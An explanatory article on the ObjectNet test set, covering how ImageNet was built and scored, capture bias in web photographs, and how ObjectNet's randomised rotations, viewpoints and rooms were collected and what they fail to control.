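# ObjectNet and the test of recognising objects in unusual poses, viewpoints and backgrounds

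## How image classifiers are trained and scored

ObjectNet is a set of 50,000 photographs of household objects that researchers use to test image classifiers, the programs that name what a photograph shows. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues introduced it in 2019 in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph the objects at home and randomly assigned each object's rotation, the camera's viewpoint and the room. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, the field's standard collection of web photographs, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Researchers disagree about why. Some of the disagreement is about what classifiers can recognise, but much of it is about how they are scored.

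### Where ImageNet's pictures come from

ImageNet began as an attempt to illustrate the nouns of WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and arranges them from general to specific, so that a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) sent each noun's synonyms to several image search engines. They added the parent word to get more results ("whippet", then "whippet dog") and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so they gathered more than 10,000 candidates per noun and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the correct ones. Several workers voted on each picture, and a hard class such as "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat". In an independent check of 80 classes, 99.7% of the pictures contained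 the labelled object.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the search query used to find each ImageNet picture had already fixed its label before workers checked it. The workers saw a grid of candidate pictures with one class description and ticked those that contained the object. They never chose between labels and did not know what the other classes were. When Tsipras and colleagues had people check 10,000 of the pictures again, 2,156 contained objects from two or more ImageNet classes. In 650 of those, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the one on the label.

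The full ImageNet collection grew to some 14 million images, but in most papers "ImageNet" means the part used in an annual competition from 2010 on. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) report that from 2012 this part had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation images and call them the test set. The classes include 120 breeds of dog alongside ordinary household goods. Of ObjectNet's 313 classes, 113 also exist in ImageNet, and the comparison between the two datasets uses these overlap classes.

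### What a classifier outputs

For each picture, a classifier of this kind produces 1,000 raw scores, one per class. A final step called softmax turns the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ into positive shares that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier answers with the class it gives the highest probability. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built their network this way in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network is now known as AlexNet, and its win in the 2012 competition turned the field towards deep neural networks. Training runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts its weights, 60 million of them in AlexNet, to maximise the average of $\log p_{\text{correct}}$, where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability the network gives the correct label. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained on random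 patches of each picture and their mirror images, a practice called augmentation. Without these the network fitted its training pictures too closely and did worse on new ones.

The shares always add up to one over the same 1,000 names, so even a photograph of something outside the list gets one of those names. During training, the model can learn to use any feature of a web photograph that raises the correct label's share, even if that feature isn't part of the object. Tsipras and colleagues give the example of the pickelhaube, the spiked German helmet. In many pictures of that class, people take the military uniform to be the main object, but the models still answer "pickelhaube", probably because uniforms so often accompany that label in ImageNet.

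### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's best guess matches the given label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among its five best guesses. If a picture is labelled "apple" and a network's first guess is "strawberry" and its second is "apple", the picture counts as wrong for top-1 and right for top-5. Russakovsky and colleagues adopted the more lenient top-5 measure for such cases, because a picture may contain both fruits while its label names only one, and the classifier has no way to determine which.

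Top-1 and top-5 accuracy can differ widely. PyTorch's documentation lists *resnet50*, a widely used network, at 76.13% top-1 and 92.86% top-5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet competition ranked entrants by top-5, and the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then retired the classification contest. Tsipras and colleagues found that top-5 overstates models' performance on pictures with a single object, because four wrong guesses go unpunished. On pictures with several objects, top-1 accuracy is about ten points lower than overall, but nearly all of that gap disappears if naming any object in the picture counts as correct. Accuracy drops by 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet under either measure, so lenient scoring does not explain the drop.

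### How a test image is prepared

Most of these networks take a square input of fixed size, usually 224 by 224 pixels, but photographs are seldom square. The standard preparation, which the PyTorch documentation describes for its original ResNet-50, is to shrink the picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, without changing its proportions. The software then keeps only the central 224 by 224 square.

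A phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is shrunk to about 341 by 256. The centre crop then removes about 59 pixels each from the left and right and 16 each from the top and bottom, leaving about 57% of the picture's area. An object near the edge may be partly or completely cut off, but the classifier is still scored on the cropped image.

Testing on only the central square of a picture does little harm with web photographs, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, as *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) notes. The procedure also changes how large objects appear. In training, the software cuts out a random region, sometimes a small one, and enlarges it to 224 pixels, while in testing it uses the large central square. Touvron and colleagues calculated that the same object therefore appears in testing at about 0.8 times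 its training size on average, and at about a third of it in the extreme case. Convolutional networks have no built-in tolerance for changes of size and have to learn it from examples. When Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on larger versions of the pictures, with crops of 288 pixels instead of 224, its top-1 accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.4%. At 64 pixels it was 29.4%. The weights and photographs were the same throughout. Accuracy therefore depends on how the pictures are prepared as well as on the model, and preparation could matter a lot more than 1.4 points on a test set whose photographers did not frame things as web photographers do.

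### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on, and it usually lowers accuracy. For example, suppose a shoe shop trains a classifier on its catalogue, where every shoe is new, clean and photographed on white paper under studio lamps. It then runs the classifier on snapshots from customers who want to return a pair. These show worn shoes on hall carpets, in poor light, often with a foot in them. The correct labels are the same, but the pictures look different from those in the catalogue.

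*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic from natural distribution shifts. In a synthetic shift, someone alters existing images by adding noise, blur or artificial fog, so they know exactly what has changed. A natural shift comes from unaltered photographs collected in a different way, as with ObjectNet, and there is no complete list of what changed. Photographs of shoes, for example, can differ in wear, light, background and camera all at once, and a single accuracy figure does not show which of these differences caused the drop in accuracy.

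### Percentage points and relative losses

If a classifier is right on 75% of one test set and 30% of another, its accuracy has fallen by 45 percentage points. This is a relative loss of 60%, since 45 is 60% of 75. The two measures are easy to confuse because papers often write percentage points with a per cent sign. Taori and colleagues, for instance, call a change from 0.80 to 0.75 "a 5% drop", which is 5 points and a relative loss of 6.25%.

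The "40-45% drop" in the ObjectNet paper is in percentage points. Barbu and colleagues report that ResNet-152 got 29% top-1 accuracy on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, so a drop of 40 to 45 points implies a starting accuracy of 69 to 74% and a relative loss close to 60%. That starting accuracy fits other results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured a ResNet-152 at 78.3% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the shared classes are only slightly harder than average. If the 40 to 45% were a relative loss, the starting accuracy would have been only about 48 to 53%.

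The size of a drop does not rank models by itself, either. Taori and colleagues imagine one classifier that goes from 80% to 75% and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second loses nearly three times as many points and is still the more accurate of the two on the new pictures. (Their remedy, effective robustness, compares a model's accuracy on the shifted set with what its ordinary accuracy predicts.)

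### Three ways to change the picture of an object

Pose means the orientation of an object relative to the camera. Three angles fix it, and they are not alike.

In-plane rotation turns the object's image like a clock hand. A mug rotated this way by 90 degrees lies on its side in the photograph, but the same part of it still faces the camera. Software can produce this change from a single photograph, except for the corners, which it must fill in.

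The other two angles are out-of-plane rotations, which turn the object in depth. Turning the mug about its upright axis can hide the handle behind it, and tipping it forward brings the opening into view. These rotations can reveal surfaces that the first photograph did not record, and rotating its pixels cannot supply them. Some of these views also give little information about the object, as when a frying pan seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin bar.

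The third way to change the picture is to change the camera viewpoint, by moving the camera while the object stays put. This can show the same side of the object as turning it would. A chair's seat looks much the same in a photograph of the upright chair from above as it does when the chair is tipped forward until its seat faces a level camera. But the background is the floor in the first photograph and the wall in the second, and a ceiling lamp lights the seat of the upright chair but the back of the tipped one. A classifier that names the first chair and misses the second may therefore be reacting to the wall or the shadows. ObjectNet's instructions set object rotation and camera viewpoint separately, and the errors that follow changes in each may have different causes.

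### Has the model failed, or has the test changed?

Recht and colleagues ran into the problem in what ought to have been its mildest form. They rebuilt the ImageNet test set from scratch, taking 10,000 new pictures from the photo site Flickr, from a similar period, and giving Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. All the models did worse, by 11 to 14 points. The best went from 83% to 72%. To find out why, they split the difference between the error rate on the old test set, $L_S$, and on the new one, $L_{S'}$, into three parts:

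$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are a model's error rates on an unlimited supply of pictures from the old source and from the new one. The last bracket is random sampling error, which accounts for about one point at most with 10,000 pictures. The first bracket is the effect of a decade of tuning models on the same old test set. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. They did not. The ranking barely changed, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. That leaves the middle bracket, a difference between the pictures themselves. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models could not generalise to pictures slightly harder than those from the old source.

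*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that most of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy came from the new pictures being harder than intended, not from a weakness of the models. Recht and colleagues had matched new pictures to old ones by the share of workers who confirmed the label, but with only about ten workers per picture, a mediocre picture sometimes gets nine votes by luck. The raw Flickr pool holds many more mediocre pictures than ImageNet does, so a Flickr picture with nine votes is probably worse than an ImageNet picture with nine. With 40 workers per picture, the old pictures averaged 85.2% and the supposedly matched new ones 80.7%. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained.

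ObjectNet's drop is three to four times as large, but Barbu and colleagues deliberately changed the rotations, viewpoints and rooms rather than trying to match ImageNet. The photographers, cameras, framing and wording of the class names changed too. Lower accuracy on such a test set may therefore reflect a failure of the model or a change in the test.

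## Why web photographs show objects from a few familiar angles

Someone who photographs a teapot usually stands it upright on a table, turns it so that the spout and handle both show, and puts it in the middle of the frame. Hardly anyone photographs the underside. Habits like these produce capture bias, the regularities that enter a dataset because photographers choose certain angles, distances and settings. ImageNet's pictures came from search engines, so they reflect the choices of the people who took them and put them online. Barbu and colleagues attribute the bias to the fact that web collections consist of pictures people wanted to share. People seldom want to share pictures of objects in odd positions or places, such as a chair lying on its back in a bathroom.

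### Which views people choose

Psychologists studied these habits decades before ImageNet. In 1981 Palmer, Rosch and Chase introduced the term "canonical view" for the angle from which people prefer to picture an object and recognise it fastest. *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) reports four experiments. In one, people rated twelve photographs of each object, taken from the front, back, side, top and angles in between. In another, they heard an object's name, pictured it and reported how much of each surface they could see. In a third, they photographed the object from the angle they liked best. All three tasks favoured much the same views, mostly three-quarter views, which show several surfaces at once. For a horse, the best-rated picture was a side view turned slightly off-axis, and the worst was the view from above. In the last experiment,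 people named the objects faster the closer the photograph was to the canonical view.

Palmer and colleagues collected ratings on a fixed set of photographs and had no exact angles. In a study published as a journal article in 1999, Blanz and colleagues gave 64 people computer models that they could turn freely on a screen. They asked them to choose brochure views that would give customers the best impression of each object. For models of cows, cars and chairs, the typical oblique view was 35 to 42 degrees round from the front and 8 to 15 degrees above level. People also usually kept familiar objects upright, setting chairs within 10 degrees of vertical in 93% of trials and cars in 85%.

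In a second experiment, 45 people read an object's name, imagined the object, and then turned the model to match what they had imagined. Ten of them also did the brochure task. People often chose a plain front or side view. The two tasks differed most clearly for the shoe. Most people showed its outer side for the brochure, but in the imagination task most looked straight down on it, as wearers do. This contradicts the earlier conclusion that people prefer the same view in every task. Web photographs are probably more like the brochure pictures, since people post them to show something to others.

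Some of the preference comes from geometry. Blanz and colleagues included invented objects that nobody had seen before, and people agreed on no favourite view of them and left them at many different tilts, but still avoided angles that hid a part or squashed the shape into a line. The rest of the preference seems to come from familiarity. People chose views of cars almost entirely from above the midline, but they showed some aircraft from below as well.

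### The same views in search results

In *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections* (2012), Mezuman and Weiss checked whether these laboratory preferences also appear online. They searched Google Images for twelve kinds of object from the 1981 experiments and sorted 100 to 400 results for each by hand into groups with similar views. For eleven of the twelve, the most common view online was the canonical view from the laboratory or its mirror image. The exception was the horse, whose most common view online had come second in the ratings.

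To cover more categories, the researchers wrote a program that summarises each picture by the direction of its edges in each part of the frame, then finds the densest cluster of summaries. A person then checked that the pictures in the cluster showed one view. They applied this method to 54 categories modelled on earlier psychology experiments and to 552 kinds of mammal, using pictures from ImageNet. Nobody had asked ImageNet's workers to pick particular views, but the pictures still favoured certain views, usually the canonical ones.

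The larger collection is also evidence that people don't simply photograph things as they usually see them. People mostly see dogs from above, but many of the canonical dog pictures are taken from the dog's height. Pedestrians see cars from the side and drivers see them from behind, but the favoured photograph is a three-quarter view. People don't always pick the most informative angle either. In more than 60% of the categories the common view was a plain side or front view, often just the face, and in only 20% was it an oblique view that shows the most of the object's shape. Most of these categories are mammals, so the percentages may not apply to objects such as kettles. A classifier trained on web photographs therefore learns from what people think makes a good picture, rather than from a sample of what they see in daily life.

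### What happens when a classifier changes datasets

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, showed that image datasets differ in recognisable ways. They trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve datasets a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. They then cut out only the cars from five of the datasets, to remove differences in scenery, and a classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. The older Caltech-101 dataset mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and PASCAL VOC showed cars from less usual angles.

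Next they measured how this affects classifiers. They took six datasets, trained a car classifier on each with 500 pictures of cars and 2,000 without, and tested every classifier on all six. The score was average precision, which reaches 100 when a classifier ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. Classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own dataset and 27.5 on the others. The one trained on ImageNet fell from 57.4 to 34.4, and the one trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 to 26.7.

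These classifiers predate deep networks, and the numbers mix several causes. Torralba and Efros name four:

- selection bias, where a dataset's makers favour certain kinds of picture, such as street scenes;
- capture bias;
- label bias, where different people use different words for the same thing ("grass" or "lawn");
- negative-set bias, where the pictures that stand for "everything else" are unrepresentative.

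Some test sets are also easier than others. A classifier trained on ImageNet to detect people scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on other test sets.

Comparing a classifier's accuracy across datasets can miss capture bias that the datasets share. Most of these datasets came from the internet, and Torralba and Efros concede that photographers' habits may be similar across all of them. If every dataset shows teapots from the same side, a classifier trained on one can be tested on another without losing any accuracy on teapots. To expose the shared habit, someone has to deliberately take photographs that break it.

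### How much the views vary

ImageNet is not completely uniform. For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of the same class, chosen because a ResNet-50 gave them the highest probability of the correct label. The annotators ticked which of sixteen factors differed, such as background, colour, lighting or pose. They ticked pose for 39,862 images, about 80%, and background for 71%. Pose was also the most common main difference, at 15,031 images.

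The "pose" label in ImageNet-X is broad, so it may overstate how much the viewing angle varies. It includes objects that merely sit in a different part of the frame, and would include a cat facing left instead of right. Annotators ticked it without recording how far the object had turned. Pose varies more than average in dog pictures but less in the group that contains clothing and home appliances, and ObjectNet consists largely of household things like these.

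Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that classifiers do comparatively well on images where pose is the main difference. Texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subtypes were linked to far more mistakes. But ImageNet's training images vary in much the same ways as its validation images, so the result covers only the kinds of poses found in the training images and doesn't show that pose is harmless in general.

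Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski (2026), in *Every9D-22M*, plotted the camera directions in ImageNet3D, a set of about 86,000 images with hand-marked object poses. The directions cluster tightly around the object's equator, which means that the camera is roughly level with the object. They then trained a model on this set to estimate an object's orientation. Its estimates were within 30 degrees of the right answer on 58.6% of ImageNet3D's own test images. The figure was 4.2% on HANDAL, a dataset of graspable objects seen from a much wider range of angles, and 10.2% on the researchers' own collection, built from videos that people made while moving round an object. Some of these errors are harmless, because a bottle turned about its axis looks the same, but allowing for symmetry raises the figures only to 64.2%, 10.0% and 28.0%. The datasets also contain different objects, and estimating an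 orientation is not the same task as naming an object, so the result is better evidence that the training views are narrow than that classifiers fail on other views.

Even the videos show objects slightly more often from the front and from a little above. Sommer and colleagues attribute this to how objects rest, because bicycles stand upright and books lie with the cover facing up. So gravity causes part of the bias, and filming from all around the object does not remove that part.

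Far larger web collections seem to have the same bias. In *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random images from LAION-2B, a huge set of captioned web pictures, and used a vision-language model to sort them into front, side and back views. Front views were heavily over-represented. Zhang and colleagues call the check preliminary, and its result calls for caution because they discarded images that the model classified with low confidence. A model trained on web pictures may well be least confident about unusual angles.

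Photographers also tend to frame objects in similar ways. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found in *Corner Cases* that objects in ImageNet sit near the centre and fill about half the picture on average.

### How a classifier scores well without learning the other sides

A test score is an average over whatever views the test contains. If $P(v)$ is the share of test pictures that show view $v$, and $a(v)$ is the classifier's accuracy on that view, then its overall accuracy is

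$$A = \sum_v P(v)\,a(v).$$

As an invented example, suppose that 95% of web photographs of teapots show a few familiar views, and that a classifier is right 80% of the time on those views and 20% of the time on the rest. Its accuracy on web photographs is 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77%. On a set of photographs in which familiar views make up only 30%, its accuracy is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38%. Learning the unfamiliar views as well as the familiar ones would raise its accuracy by 3 points on the web photographs and 42 points on the other set.

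Training also gives little weight to unusual views. It maximises an average over the training pictures, so a view that makes up 1% of them contributes only 1% of the terms. The network only needs features that separate the usual pictures of teapots from the usual pictures of everything else, and it can learn these without representing the teapot as a solid object with a back and a base. The test pictures come from the same web, so the score does not reveal this shortcut.

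Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found this kind of narrow learning for a much simpler change, a shift of the picture by one pixel. Training on random crops should make a network's output stay the same when a picture shifts slightly, a property called invariance, but photographers had already narrowed the range of pictures the network saw. When Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, they found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. A network can classify every training picture correctly if it is invariant only to shifts of centred close-ups, and training does not push it to do the same for a small terrier at the far end of a garden.

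Azulay and Weiss tested this on 1,000 validation images. They measured how closely each image resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, then moved the crop by one pixel. The network's answer almost never changed on the most typical images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time on the least typical ones, although no person could see the one-pixel shift. To check whether the atypical images were just close calls between two classes, where a small change could flip the answer, they also measured how much the probability of the top class changed. This change too was much larger for atypical images.

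Their experiment concerns position and size, not pose. Pose should be harder, because random cropping gives the network shifted copies of each picture but can't turn a photograph of a teapot's front into one of its base.

### Rare views, missing views and views tied to a class

The bias can leave a classifier short of a view in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

The training data includes only a few examples of a rare view. If one teapot picture in a hundred shows the pot from above, 1,300 pictures include about 13 such views. A large network can memorise those 13 without learning what teapots in general look like from above. More web photographs help, because a hundred times as many pictures would include about 1,300 views from above.

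Some views, such as the underside of an iron, may be missing entirely from a small enough dataset. The classifier then gets no training on that view, and an ordinary test set does not penalise it for getting the view wrong. How it classifies such a picture depends on what it learned from the iron's other sides, or from the undersides of other classes of object. Collecting more pictures from people with the same habits does not help if none of them ever turns the iron over, so someone has to photograph the underside deliberately.

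A view tied to a class is a worse problem, because it can mislead a classifier even when it is common in the data. If people photograph plates from above and mugs from the side, the training pictures taken from above might include 1,000 plates and 10 mugs. The angle alone then favours "plate" by 100 to 1. This helps on web photographs, where the same odds hold, but it pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer when a mug is seen from above, so its mistakes should be concentrated on "plate" rather than scattered across classes. More web data would not fix this by itself, since ten times as many pictures would include 10,000 plates and 100 mugs, which is the same ratio. Enough pictures of mugs from above might help the network learn finer cues, such as the handle, that outweigh the angle.

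Backgrounds can mislead models in the same way. Fatima and colleagues give the example of sea lions, which appear beside water so often that models learn to associate the two.

Randomly choosing the rotation, viewpoint and room for each photograph, as in ObjectNet, is meant to remove the correlation between view and class. It also fills the test with views that are rare or missing in web photographs. A mug lying on its side on a bathroom floor may be unfamiliar in rotation, viewpoint and room at once.

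## How the ObjectNet photographs were collected

Barbu and colleagues chose the rotation, viewpoint and room for each photograph at random so that these would not give away the object's label, and therefore call them ObjectNet's controls. Existing photographs cannot be randomised in this way, so the team had to commission new ones. Designing the procedure and the app took three years and collecting the photographs took another, according to MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world's best computer vision models*. Barbu and colleagues said the hardest parts included finding a principled procedure and stopping workers from "gaming" it.

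### From request to photograph

The team began with a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 because the objects were hard to move (beds) or unsafe to handle (fire alarms), or because people disagreed about what the word meant (armbands). They dropped another 52, such as golf clubs, because they were too rare. That left 313 classes, including air fresheners and Ziploc bags.

A worker on Mechanical Turk saw ten of these names and either picked an object they had at home or asked for ten more. Workers choosing freely among all the classes would have sent far too many photographs of the most common objects, so the system offered more common objects less often. The classes came out fairly even, with about 160 photographs each and a standard deviation of 44.

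After a worker picked an object, such as a chair, a QR code moved the task to their phone, where an app described the object in one to four words and asked whether they had one. The app did not show a picture, because that might have steered workers towards objects that looked like it. The only exceptions were forks and spoons, for which Barbu and colleagues provided rough sketches because people could not agree on what to call two of their sides.

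Next the app showed a rectangular box with two faces labelled, for example as the front and top of a chair. Two labels are enough to determine the box's orientation. Objects that look the same all the way round an axis got one label, and ball-shaped objects got none. The box started upright with its front facing the worker, then turned to the randomly chosen pose. A second animation showed whether to hold the camera above the object, at 45 degrees to it, or level with its side.

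The worker carried the chair to the assigned room, which was a kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom, and posed it. The app drew the box in its final position over the live camera picture, and the worker lined the chair up with it and took the photograph. Barbu and colleagues found that both the animation and the overlay were necessary, because workers otherwise misunderstood the pose or forgot it on the way. In about a third of the trials, the app also illustrated the target rotation with a 3D model of a car, which is not one of the 313 classes.

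Workers chose where in the room to put the object, how tidy the room should be, and how to keep the object in position, such as a chair balanced on one leg. Some held their objects and others propped them up. They turned soft things such as shirts like any other object, but decided for themselves how the cloth fell. At the end, the app asked whether the photograph showed the right kind of object and whether it was too blurry. The task took about a minute and a half, and workers earned 10 dollars an hour on average, or about 25 cents a photograph.

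### 600 combinations and 160 photographs

Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations. With about 160 photographs in a typical class, at least 440 of the 600 have none. Pooling classes helps. The 113 overlap classes contain 18,574 photographs in total, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). If the random draws had come out perfectly even, the photographs would divide up like this:

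| Photographs that share | In one class | In all overlap classes |
|---|---|---|
| a room | 40 | 4,644 |
| a viewpoint | 53 | 6,191 |
| a rotation | 3 | 371 |
| a room, a viewpoint and a rotation | 0.3 | 31 |

The usual formula for sampling error shows what these numbers can support. If a classifier's true accuracy on some kind of photograph is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ of them will typically miss by about

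$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a classifier that is right 30% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 0.7 percentage points with 4,644 photographs, 2.4 points with 371, and 26 points with three.

ObjectNet can show whether objects are harder to recognise in bathrooms than in kitchens on average. Because the draws were random, the bathroom and kitchen photographs have about the same mix of rotations, viewpoints and classes, and a difference of a few points between the two groups is unlikely to be luck. ObjectNet can also compare rotations across all the classes, though less precisely. It cannot show which rotations of a teapot are hard, because it has only about three teapots in each rotation. It is also weak for studying how the controls combine. An upside-down object in a bathroom might be harder to recognise than its rotation or background alone would suggest, but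 with 31 photographs for each full combination of controls, the error is about 8 points. A study of combinations would therefore have to group many rotations together.

Small groups are especially misleading when sorted by score. Suppose a classifier names 30% of objects correctly in every room. With 40 photographs per room, chance alone would put the best of the four rooms about 15 percentage points above the worst, on average. Averaging over many classes does not remove this gap, because the luckiest room in each class is ranked first.

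Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms within each class from best to worst and then averaged over the classes. This makes sense because the hard room for a kettle may be the easy one for a pillow, and a plain average over classes would hide that. But chance could account for much of the 15-point gap they report between the best and worst rooms. Comparing all the kitchens with all the bathrooms would avoid this problem.

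The procedure also did not ask anyone to photograph the same object in several poses, a gap that more photographs collected the same way would not fill. Each photograph began with a new choice of object. If a classifier misses an upside-down chair in a bathroom, researchers cannot check whether it would have recognised the same chair the right way up. ObjectNet's evidence about pose therefore comes from comparing groups of photographs that show different objects in different homes.

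### Which photographs the team kept

In total, 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, about 16 each. The team checked every one by hand and kept 50,000. At 25 cents per photograph submitted, wages would have cost roughly $24,000, or a little under 50 cents for each photograph kept.

The most common fault, in 23% of the photographs, was that the worker did not have the object and photographed a picture of it on a screen. The team removed these because models recognise most of them very easily, perhaps because the pictures on the screens came from the web. Centralised workplaces that employ people to do Mechanical Turk tasks produced 20% of the photographs. Many workers there would have used the same few backgrounds, which defeats the purpose of assigning rooms at random. In 10% of the photographs, the object was in the wrong room or, much more rarely, the image included a face or other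 private information. Some photographs had more than one of these faults. According to MIT News, some workers also tried to be helpful by labelling their objects or setting them against white backgrounds, which ObjectNet was meant to avoid.

The people who checked the photographs were told to reject only those that clearly broke the rules. If they had thrown out everything they could not recognise, the dataset would have contained only objects that people find easy, which would have biased any comparison with models in people's favour. Lenient checking risks letting wrong photographs through, and a later section covers how many labels are wrong. Barbu and colleagues argue that the risk is small because mistakes cluster by worker. Workers who understood the task did it almost perfectly, while the others got nearly every photograph wrong, so a baffling picture from a reliable worker probably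 shows what its label says.

This permissiveness is another difference from ImageNet, unrelated to pose. ImageNet's pictures had to win a vote among workers, and in the case that Engstrom and colleagues studied, a slightly looser vote lowered models' accuracy by several points. ObjectNet's filter was looser by design, so some of its difficulty may come from photographs that would have failed ImageNet's vote. It is hard to say how much, because ObjectNet has no record of how often strangers agreed with each label.

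### No training set, a licence and a red border

Most image datasets have a training set and a test set drawn from the same source. ObjectNet has only a test set, because Barbu and colleagues wanted to avoid correlations between training and test pictures that a large model can pick up but a person cannot see. People don't need these correlations to recognise, for example, a kettle in a kitchen they have never been in.

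ObjectNet is released under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which allows research and commercial use, with two added clauses. One forbids using ObjectNet to tune the parameters of any model. This ban appears in capital letters in the README file, which Ali Borji copied into *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020) on GitHub. Without it, researchers could briefly train an existing network on some of the pictures, as they usually do with a new dataset, and the network's score would rise partly because it had learned patterns specific to that dataset. Barbu and colleagues broke the rule once to show that such training helped much less on ObjectNet than on other datasets. The rule prevents other researchers from repeating that experiment or trying a better version of it.

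The ban on tuning a model's parameters also leaves a loophole, because a team can still train twenty models on other data, test them all on ObjectNet and publish the best. Doing this often enough tunes models to the test without breaking the licence. Barbu and colleagues seem to have had this in mind when they wrote that their platform was automated enough to replace ObjectNet regularly with new photographs. In TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks*, Dan Gutfreund, a member of the team, says that most of the work went into the procedure and that collecting more data would now be fairly quick.

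For a public contest the following year, entrants received only the list of classes, according to *IBM-MIT launch new AI challenge to push the limits of object recognition* (2020), an announcement from the MIT-based Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM). They uploaded their models, and the organisers ran them on photographs that the entrants never saw.

Each ObjectNet photograph has a thin red border to help prevent researchers from training on it by accident. Researchers who gather millions of pictures from the web can easily include test images without noticing, as had already happened with a well-known collection of bird photographs, some of which turned out to be in ImageNet. The licence's other added clause requires anyone who posts an ObjectNet photograph online to keep the border. Someone who finds a picture with such a border can run a reverse image search to find out which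 test set it belongs to. This relies on researchers' cooperation, since a program that collects pictures will not detect the border unless it is written to do so.

Users have to remove the border before testing. Barbu and colleagues described it as one pixel wide, but it is two pixels wide in the released files, and the code for the ObjectNet contest crops off two. Removing only one pixel leaves a red frame around every picture. The standard centre crop removes this frame anyway, so the error should matter only to people who give the model the whole photograph.

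### What the controls leave uncontrolled

Workers could match the 50 rotations only approximately. Barbu and colleagues chose the rotations by spreading points evenly over a sphere and moving those near the equator or a pole exactly onto it. Fifty evenly spread points are about 30 degrees apart, and workers could match a pose only to within about 20 degrees, depending on the axis, so many objects must have ended up closer to a neighbouring rotation than to the one on their label. This should make the effect of rotation look smaller than it is, because photographs with different labels overlap in pose. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, suggested using phones' built-in augmented-reality software, which can track the position of a camera or an object much more accurately than a worker can by eye.

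Random assignment also does not guarantee that the finished photographs are random, because some objects are hard to turn and the team's checks removed more photographs from some settings than from others. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that pose is still correlated with class, and that the actual rotations are spread less evenly than the ones they asked for. Colour can still give some classes away. The boxes also introduced a slight bias, since a chair with no obvious front does not fit the instructions.

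Hands are a harder problem because a mug stands upright by itself, but someone has to hold it or prop it up to keep it tilted at 45 degrees. The photographs with the strangest rotations therefore probably also show the most fingers, which cover part of the object and add something the label does not name. If a classifier does worse on those photographs, the cause may be the tilt or the hand, and randomising the rotation cannot separate them because the hand comes with the tilt. Another reviewer raised this problem and pointed out that the team had not controlled how cluttered the scene was or whether something hid part of the object. In a reply that NeurIPS also published, Barbu and colleagues agreed that people are more likely to hold certain shapes at certain angles, and argued that removing more biases would probably have lowered the models' scores further. That is plausible for biases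 that help a model, such as a hand that suggests the object is a tool, but hands that hide the object could already be lowering the scores.

Computer graphics would have allowed exact control over pose, viewpoint and background. The team decided against it because models recognise objects more easily in rendered pictures than in real ones, and because a library of 3D chairs contains far fewer shapes than people's homes do. Using real homes also introduced variation that the team did not control. Many of the photographs come from outside the United States, and MIT News mentions ripe oranges that are green and clothes with unfamiliar cuts. If a classifier fails to recognise a green orange on its side in a bedroom, the cause may be the colour rather than the pose or background.

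The test is also limited to indoor objects that many people own and can safely pick up or push around. It includes no animals, trees, buildings or objects fixed to a wall, so the results are weak evidence of how well a classifier would recognise, for example, an overturned lorry.

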